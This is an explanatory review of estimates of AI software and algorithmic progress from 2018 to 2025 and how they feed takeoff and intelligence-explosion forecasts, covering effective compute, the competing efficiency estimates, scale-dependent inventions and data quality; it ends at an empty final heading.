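# Is AI's rate of progress from 2018 to 2025 typical of software? Base rates and reference classes in takeoff forecasts

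## What would it mean for AI's recent rate of progress to be typical?

A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Nobody has seen one, and forecasts of its length range from days to years. Most forecasters start with the observed speed of AI progress between about 2018 and 2025, then adjust it to account for AI systems eventually doing the research that humans do now.

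People who agree on the measurements can still disagree on the forecast. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023) models what happens once AI begins to automate AI research. His best guess was that AI would take one to twelve months to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them. His main reason, as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, was that human-level AI would multiply the research effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and that software was already doubling in efficiency roughly once a year.

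Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the recent rate much higher than Davidson did, at around ten times a year, and yet he is the more doubtful of the two about an explosion. He suspects that a good part of the gain came from a handful of inventions that pay off more the bigger the training run, in years when training runs grew very quickly. If the hardware stopped growing, much of the gain might stop with it. He still expects automated research to speed things up, but he gives only about a 15% chance to software improving a hundred-thousand-fold in a year. (The two forecasts don't answer quite the same question. The disagreement over what the recent rate is good for is real all the same.)

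Suppose ten times the research effort made software improve ten times as fast. This overstates the speed-up, because improvements tend to get harder to find, but it shows roughly how much the starting rate matters. Software that had been doubling once a year would double ten times in a year, a gain of about 1,000-fold, while software that had been improving by 28% a year would gain about 12-fold.

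### Software, compute and effective compute

Developers can make an AI system more capable by using more compute or by using compute better. "Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into training, running or experimenting on AI systems. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. "Software progress" is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", but Ho avoids the phrase because he thinks better data may account for most of the improvement. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides AI progress the same way, into hardware and whatever converts hardware into ability.

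Software has no natural unit, so researchers measure its progress by how many times less compute new methods need to match the results of old ones. Multiplying a developer's actual compute by this factor gives "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed to do as well.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports figures that make a handy example. They come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Davidson's model against data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Compute for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and software efficiency grew 3.0-fold. So take a laboratory that trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, better methods reach the same ability with about 33 units. By then the laboratory also has 360 units to spend, and with the new methods those 360 units do what 1,080 units would have done before. Effective compute has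 grown nearly elevenfold in a year, though the laboratory's computing power has not even quadrupled. (Crox's own total is 10.7; the small difference looks like rounding.)

The example assumes that the threefold saving is the same for a small training run and a huge one. If a new method instead saves twofold on a small run and a hundredfold on a large one, then the software has no single efficiency, and part of what looks like software progress comes from the growth of compute. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the savings from a few important inventions did grow with the size of the run.

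### Three things that people call the rate of progress

The narrowest meaning of "progress" is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. This is also the closest to what "software progress" ought to mean. In the example, that compute falls from 100 units to 33. Work on software outside AI often uses a similar measure, which is how much faster this year's program solves last year's problem on the same machine.

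Growth in measured ability is what most people have in mind when they say that AI is moving fast. Its units are scores on tests, or the length of task that a system can complete, and it mixes software with compute. A simple model shows how. Suppose ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so that

ability = a + b × log₁₀(compute × software efficiency),

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase buys. A year of 3.6-fold compute growth adds 0.56b points and a year of threefold software growth adds 0.48b, for a total of about 1.03b. Now freeze the hardware. The same year of software work adds 0.48b, less than half as much. A forecaster who takes the rate from a chart of test scores and applies it to a world with fixed hardware has therefore more than doubled the contribution of software without noticing.

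Growth in total effective compute is the broadest of the three, at 10.7-fold a year on Crox's figures. It suits forecasts of when AI will reach a given level if both inputs keep growing.

The meaning of a forecast can depend heavily on the unit of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than a year. Using the figures above, three years of progress is a factor of about 1,200 if it means growth in total effective compute, but 27 if it means software progress alone.

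Similar rates of progress can measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes compares three well-known rates for language models, which amount to efficiency doubling every 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first two measure the efficiency of training a model, while the third measures the efficiency of running one after training, so the third doesn't independently confirm the first two. Byrnes thinks the two kinds of improvement have different causes.

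### Converting doubling times into yearly factors

Some authors report a doubling time, others a yearly factor, and others a percentage. If efficiency doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A yearly factor F corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log F months. Efficiency doubles when the compute needed for a task halves, so the halving time for compute equals the doubling time for efficiency.

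| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Yearly growth | Total over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 900% | 10 million |
| 7.6 months | 3.0 | 200% | about 2,200 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 183% | about 1,450 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 100% | 128 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 68% | about 38 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 41% | about 11 |
| 2.8 years | 1.28 | 28% | about 5.6 |

The last column covers seven years, the same length of time as 2018 to 2025. Over that time, doubling every 8 months multiplies a quantity by 128 times as much as doubling every 2 years.

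These rates are easy to mix by accident. Davidson's forecast of one to twelve months assumes that software doubles about once a year, but a worked example that Astral Codex Ten reprints in the same account assumes a doubling every two years. In the example, 20,000 researchers take two years to achieve a doubling, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of human-level AI, the easy gains are gone and a doubling takes a hundred times as many researcher-years, or 4 million. With 100 million AI researchers, the next doubling therefore takes 0.04 years, which is about two weeks, though the example gives about a month. Using a one-year doubling time instead would halve the result.

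### Takeoff, base rates and the software intelligence explosion

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster compares a new case to, and a base rate is how often or how fast something happened in those cases. Someone estimating the cost of a new bridge might look up how far earlier bridges ran over budget. For AI software after automation, the reference class could be language models since 2018, machine learning as a whole, or all software for which records exist, and these may give different base rates.

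Here a "fast" takeoff means one that takes about a year or less, unless an author defines it otherwise. Some people have much shorter periods in mind. In the scenario in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. Davidson prefers to measure takeoff as the time from when AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it can perform all of them. His best guess is that the second level takes 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with no help from AI itself, developers would get from the first level to the second in just under four years. If hardware stayed fixed and software improved threefold a year, they would need more than eight.

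AI would be helping with the research by then. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Better software means more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, who improve the software again. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the usual model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Researchers estimate r from past software progress and past research effort, so this part of the forecast also depends on the base rate.

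### Why forecasters use the years from 2018 to 2025

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. It used the transformer, a neural-network design from the year before that soon replaced older designs for handling text. Over the next few years, developers found that they could keep improving much the same system by making it larger and training it on more text, so they spent more on doing so. From 2024, they also trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

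Forecasters are drawn to these years partly because the data exist. Ho says that estimating software progress requires each model's release date, a measure of its ability and an estimate of its training compute. Outsiders can often supply all three for language models, which are broadly similar to one another, though compute figures are patchy. Forecasters also favor this period because the systems that take over AI research may well descend from these language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* recommends extrapolating from language models even if something else replaces them, since the replacement would most likely start where they stop, "going at the same rate".

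### A trend can continue without being typical

That recommendation assumes that one series of numbers will continue as it has. Someone who calls the rate typical is comparing that series with others and claiming that software in general improves about this fast. Both claims lead a forecaster to the same number, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

Whether a rate of progress is typical is a separate question from whether it will last. Computer chips improved for decades at a rate that hardly any other manufactured product has matched. Progress at an ordinary rate, meanwhile, can be about to end. Byrnes describes fitting a training program to a particular set of chips, where engineers might gain a factor of 20 over a slapdash first version, but the gains then stop because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

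Treating AI as typical has already led forecasters to underestimate its progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, an influential forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Her main evidence on software, according to Astral Codex Ten, was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Programs for a standard kind of optimisation problem had shown a similar trend over 21 years, and a survey of six fields suggested similar or slightly slower progress. Because all these were narrow problems that researchers could work on directly, she lowered her estimate to near 30% a year. Crox's figure, taken from Epoch AI, was 200%. Her adjustment explains only part of the gap, since halving every 16 months is still only 68% a year. Extending the later trend in language models would have given a better forecast, but that would not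 show that the trend was normal for software or that it would last.

A forecaster can simply extend the trend if the conditions behind it continue. A software intelligence explosion changes those conditions, which is why it matters whether the rate is typical. Hardware stops growing and AI systems replace the human researchers, neither of which happened between 2018 and 2025. If other software had improved threefold a year without rapidly growing compute, that would be some reason to expect AI software to improve that fast too. If other software usually improves by 28% a year, the forecaster has to explain what made AI different and judge whether that cause would still be present.

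But a slow base rate need not mean a slow takeoff. Byrnes believes that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and one later correction to its training recipe. He still expects a sudden takeoff, because he thinks researchers get close to the limit of a method quickly and then have little left to find. He expects a future kind of AI, one that needs far less compute and data than language models, to reach its own limit just as quickly, though he does not regard the analogy as strong evidence.

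## How fast did AI software improve between 2018 and 2025?

Estimates of AI software progress range from less than one doubling a year to a sixtyfold gain a year. Nearly all come from two methods. In the fixed-level method, researchers pick a level of ability and track how much compute developers need to reach it. In the statistical method, they fit a formula relating ability to compute and release date across a large collection of models, then calculate the rate of progress from it. Both methods usually count only the compute used in a model's final training run, not in the experiments before it.

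### Holding ability fixed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the fixed-level method to image recognition. Their target was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection.

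Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, mostly using public code, and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute this took by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The 16-month doubling time that Cotra used comes from these results.

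Small choices about training considerably affected the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how quickly the networks adjusted during training often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

For a harder target on the same images, matching the score of a network called ResNet-50, the doubling time was 17 months, close to the figure for the easier target. Machine translation improved much faster, by 61-fold in three years, doubling about every six months. Hernandez and Brown also found doubling times of four months for the game of Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, but those figures cover a year or less and mostly reflect one research group improving its own system.

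The 16- and 17-month figures may have agreed by luck. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only a network's top guess. Their estimates were 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and about three weeks for 88%, which would be a gain of roughly 250,000-fold a year. An old design can often reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, or be unable to reach it at all.

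The fixed-level method also can't measure progress made before some system first reached the chosen level. Hernandez and Brown think this makes their figure too low, because the invention that first makes an ability practical may save far more compute than the refinements that follow. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing method to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

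### Fitting a formula to many models

The statistical method avoids choosing a level by averaging over many of them. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, it needs a lot of data in return, and it assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right. In its simplest form the formula is

ability = a + k × ln(compute) + g × (years since the start),

where k is how much ability rises with compute and g is how much it rises in a year if compute stays the same. A year of better software is then worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/k). Since k sits underneath g in that exponent, a modest error in k can change the answer enormously. And k is hard to pin down, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software.

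Erdil and Besiroglu applied a more elaborate version, which treats compute and the number of training images separately, to more than a hundred image-recognition models. They found that better software had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They think Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate partly because AlexNet's score was easy to reach.

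Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, moved the method to language. They collected over 400 models, of which 231 had enough published detail to use, dating from 2012 to 2023. Ability here means how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and in another standard collection of English text. Their starting point was an established formula for prediction error:

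error = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They let the "effective" N and D grow by a constant percentage each year, so that a later model performs as though it were bigger and had read more than it really had. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth in efficiency.

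The study tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. It gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. The interval is much wider when the estimate is recalculated on updated data. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives a yearly factor between 1.5 and 64 for the same study, with the central figure still around 3.

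### Estimates from newer models

The word-prediction study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. Newer estimates use scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which reflect both pre-training and post-training.

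AI models now score near the maximum on most tests within a year or two, so no single test can show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assigns each model an ability rating and each test a difficulty rating on the same scale, and the gap between them predicts the model's score on that test.

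To separate compute from software, they first looked at three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Each generation has four models of different sizes, built with the same methods and data, so compute should explain most of the difference in ability between them. The average k was 0.168. They then used k to calculate how much of each leading model's ability its compute did not explain. That part rose by 0.297 units a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

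The compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, but this estimate is based on only twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone, with a k of 0.20, gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives a factor of 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, and they put the whole range at 1 to 50.

They also tried other approaches on much the same data, which gave central estimates from 2.7 to 20. Estimating k from all the models at once, regardless of who made them or when, gave 2.7. This is probably too low, because it counts some of the gains from software as gains from compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20. A fixed-level version gave 2 to 400 depending on the level, with a median of about 10.

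In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) mainly used the fixed-level method. He took about 80 models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For every fifth point on the index, he picked out the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights he calls subjective, gives a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

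The higher figure depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, where the compute requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody invented a tenfold improvement that week. He shows that the line stays very steep without Grok 3, but the 45 level still looks like an outlier. Leaving out that level and keeping his other weights lowers the average from 57 to about 25. The median barely changes, so it is the better summary.

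Two Alibaba models also support a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year. Overall, Scher estimates about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year also includes post-training, and he gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He also lists a statistical estimate of 3-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold. The table gives every rate as the factor by which the compute requirement falls in a year.

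| Source | Evidence | Method | Central rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed level | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Over 100 image-recognition models | Statistical | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical | 2.7× | 1.8–5.3× (95%); later 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 tests | Statistical, with k from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× (across three Llama generations) |
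| Scher | About 80 language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed level | 16× median, 57× weighted | 2–200× (80%, around his own guess of 20×) |
| Ho's review | Earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### Catching up is different from advancing

Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how quickly better software would raise the best available ability if compute stayed fixed. A software intelligence explosion depends on frontier progress, so forecasters can't use his 16 or 60 directly in a takeoff forecast.

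Catch-up may well be faster because followers know the result is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can use the leader's model to train their own. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a Google language model, using 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation also doesn't obviously help the leader, who has no better model to copy.

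Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main analysis in 2025. Scher thinks this is a mistake when estimating catch-up, because future developers will be able to learn from existing models. Including distilled models lowered Ho and colleagues' estimated rate only from 6 to 5. But this is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because laboratories often don't disclose which models they distilled or which models learned from text written by other models.

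But frontier progress may not be slower. Hernandez and Brown's point about AlphaGo suggests that the largest compute savings may come before anyone has built a system with a given ability, and the fixed-level method can't measure those savings.

### Missing post-training and flattering tests

Post-training makes some estimates too low and others too high. The 2024 language study omits its benefits, so its rate is too low as a measure of overall progress. Newer studies include many of the benefits because they use the test scores of finished models, but they mostly lack figures for post-training compute, so they understate how much compute those models took. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, but he names Grok 4 as an exception.

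Ho and Berg (2025), cited in Ho's review, estimate that early reasoning models reduced the training compute needed to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests by about tenfold. But reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and none of the rates in the table are adjusted for this. There is no good estimate of how fast post-training itself improves. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of threefold a year, but gave no reasoning for it.

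Developers can also tune models to do well on well-known tests without making them much more useful. Ho and colleagues looked for this in 2025 by comparing tests on which major laboratories had reported results with tests on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, a gap that chance could explain. For comparison, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. But with the value of k they used, 0.12 units equals the gain from doubling compute, so an effect too small to detect in the scores could still matter to an efficiency estimate. The comparison also can't reveal a weakness that all tests share, such as being tidier than real work. Ho says tuning makes him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some ability to new tasks.

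### Whitfill's objection

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes the most damaging criticism of the statistical method. Some laboratories have better software than others at any given time, but the formula in the 2024 language study treats software quality as depending only on the date. A laboratory that knows how good its software is will also take that into account when deciding how much compute and data to use.

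The formula doesn't measure software quality directly. If laboratories with better software also use more data, it therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates software progress. It makes the opposite errors if laboratories with better software use less data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between software quality and data gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%.

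We can't tell from theory whether the 2024 study overestimated or underestimated progress, but Whitfill found evidence of an overestimate. In controlled experiments, where the software stays the same, the exponent β that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37. The 2024 study estimated it at around 0.04. Because the study divides by β to calculate the rate of progress, it may have overstated that rate by a factor of about nine. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

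If the correction applied to the whole estimate, it would divide the growth rate by nine, not the yearly factor. Software that seemed to double every 8 months would then double every 6 years, or improve by about 12% a year, which is well below any rate in the table. But Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass. It concerns the efficient use of data, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the size of the language models in its dataset.

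The Llama method partly answers the objection. The software is the same within one Llama generation, so differences in software quality can't distort k in the way Whitfill describes. But the method uses only twelve models. Hernandez and Brown's estimate is more reliable, because they mostly trained the networks themselves and counted the operations. Their result is old and concerns images, but it would be hard to reconcile with AI software in general improving by only 12% a year.

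### How much of the base rate is secure?

A simpler comparison also points to a rate well above Whitfill's lowest case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad exam. Ho estimates that this improvement equates to a compute saving of 2- to 5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has access to data that outsiders don't, has guessed about 4-fold.

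Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all give estimates of several-fold improvement a year, but these estimates are less independent than they look. He worked on the review and two of the studies in the table, and both Scher and the 2025 study of Llama models used Epoch AI's compute figures. An error in those figures would affect several rows of the table.

Very high rates also seem implausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, software would have become nearly a million times more efficient between them, compared with about 700 times at 3-fold a year. Yet the two designs are not very different. Better data and inventions that help more at larger scale could explain much of a million-fold gain, but Ho isn't sure they would be enough.

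We can be fairly confident that the compute needed to match an existing language model fell by more than half each year. It likely fell several-fold, but current evidence can't really distinguish 3-fold from 10-fold. Ho's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year equals one to about five and a half doublings a year, and doublings are the more relevant measure for a forecast that speeds progress up by some multiple. The rate of progress at the frontier with compute held fixed matters most for a takeoff forecast, but it is less certain than any of these figures because every study drew on years when developers kept adding compute.

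## How much of the improvement depended on growing compute?

A tenfold yearly rate of software progress implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network on each word, and it keeps track of context and word order in newer ways. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that such changes could add up to so large a gain. The remaining explanations are better data and inventions that help more at larger scale. If those inventions account for much of the gain, the measured rate of software progress depends on compute continuing to grow, and compute doesn't grow in a software intelligence explosion.

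### Inventions that pay off more at larger scale

On a graph of ability against the logarithm of training compute, each set of methods has a rising line. Most estimates assume that better software moves the line to the left by the same distance everywhere. But better software can also make the line steeper, which is called a scale-dependent improvement. The gap between the old and new lines then widens as compute grows, so a developer who keeps training bigger models saves a larger factor of compute every year, even without inventing anything.

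Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 language study implied for 2012 to 2023. They began by swapping older parts into a small modern Transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer parts saved little compute. A newer activation function, the rule by which each unit responds to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and the choice of schedule for slowing down learning changed it by less than 5%. The biggest savings were a little under twofold.

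These savings also overlapped. Multiplying four of them predicts a 3.43-fold gain, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all four older parts. An old part may do more harm in a new design than in its original one, which would exaggerate each invention's value. Including estimates from other research still left the total below 100-fold.

So they looked for the rest at larger scales. They trained a range of Transformers and a range of LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced for handling text. At about 10^15 FLOP the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at about 3×10^16 it was 26 times as efficient. The fitted curves have the form

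excess error = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and excess error is the part of the prediction error that a better model could remove. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

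The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Kaplan scaling, the advice from 2020, put most of any extra compute into size, while Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, increases size and text in equal proportion. They give similar results for medium-sized runs but diverge for larger ones, because Kaplan scaling trains very large models on too little text.

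Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, for training runs that reached 2×10^23 FLOP. That 2025 compute figure follows a trend line for notable models, and GPT-4 had already used about a hundred times as much in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of nearly ten. Together these make up 91% of the gain, counting each doubling equally, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, they estimate a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.23-fold a year.

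A yearly rate of this kind depends on what the newest models are compared with. Suppose the same Transformer design, with mixture-of-experts added, is trained on more compute every year, and nobody invents anything after the first year. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is twice that of ordinary Transformers in both the first year and the last, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

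Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman 2026) reports the results of the same accounting with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to the Transformer, which was invented in 2017. Without that switch, the doubling time would be far longer.

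### How far the small experiments reach

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying the results at 10^23 means extending the curves across at least six powers of ten. Ho counts about five powers of ten from the largest Transformer runs, and calls even that extrapolation heroic. The curves could bend in that range. LSTMs might also do better at large scale than the extrapolated curves, because researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs.

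A revised version of the analysis lowers the gain by 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. It also varies the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, which gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Over eleven years, that is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so the yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total.

Some later work suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at any scale, but Tillman cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain for runs of 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

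Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the training that produces reasoning models. Tillman thinks this training also works better at scale, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them, and small models seem to stop improving early. He considers this evidence only suggestive. The question matters because reasoning training probably produced the biggest single jump in ability of the past few years.

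### Better data as the other explanation

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that mostly came from data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Newer ones learn from filtered text and large amounts of synthetic data, which other models generate to target the skills that developers want and tests measure. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 model family, which has almost the same design and training method as Llama 2 but does far better on tests. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data and each have revenue of around a billion dollars a year. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with compute held fixed.

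*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports an experiment much like this one. The experimenters chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which holds web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to pick out useful pages. The experimenters measured ability by scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

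Multiplied together, those gains would come to 44-fold, but the combined gain was smaller. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains overlapped, as they did for Gundlach and colleagues, or noise in the test scores distorted the combined estimate. In both experiments, changes to the Transformer since 2019 saved little compute in small models.

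This is good evidence that data mattered more than design in small models. It is weaker evidence for Millidge's version of the argument, because the experiment tested better selection of web text but not synthetic or expert-written text. The gain from selection may also shrink with scale. A small model has limited capacity, which low-quality text would waste, whereas a large one can learn from nearly everything, and strict filtering would make it train on the same pages many times. Tillman cites a study in which, given enough compute, not filtering at all worked best.

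An older comparison of data sets, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also suggests a limit to how much better data can save. The researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold saving for their own data set, but most of the common web data sets were within threefold of one another. Both figures are far below a factor of a million.

Still, Ho notes that AI systems have kept improving over the past year although training compute hardly grew. Data explains this improvement, which scale-dependence can't.

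Progress from better data might continue with fixed hardware, since it needn't depend on larger training runs, but developers achieved it with inputs that were also growing. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on human-made data has risen three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. For both synthetic data and distillation, the usual estimates also leave out the compute that went into the larger model from which the smaller one learns.

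### How fast the inputs grew

Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year, according to the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. At that rate, it would grow roughly 23,000-fold in seven years. Chips became cheaper over the same period, but by far less than that, so most of the growth came from higher spending. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, which would be 27-fold over seven years.

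In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, someone who used 70 times the resources for one noticeable improvement would conclude that the method was failing. Published curves for language models also show that halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times as much compute.

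Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of how long software alone would have taken to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If software improved threefold a year, it contributed a factor of about 20 in the nearly three years between the two models. Compute contributed a factor of 70, for a total of about 1,400. With no growth in compute, software improving at the same rate would have taken about six and a half years to produce the same gain.

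Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that growth in compute will slow around 2029, because of limits on either investment or chip production. It estimates that AI chips already took up about 15% of chip factories' capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before further growth required new factories. AI progress might not slow until two or three years after growth in compute does.

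In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. Reasoning training began with little compute, so it could expand very quickly for a while. He thinks it has perhaps a tenfold increase left before it uses as much compute as pre-training, and maybe another tenfold after that. Overall, he guesses that growing compute will matter about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. He doesn't rule out a new way of using compute that starts small and then expands, as reasoning training did.

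OpenAI has published a chart in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and it argues that better models bring in the revenue to pay for the next ones. Ord accepts the figures but suspects that the causation runs mostly the other way, with revenue determining how much compute the company can afford. Either way, another seven years at the old pace would mean another 23,000-fold increase in compute.

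### What happens if compute growth slows

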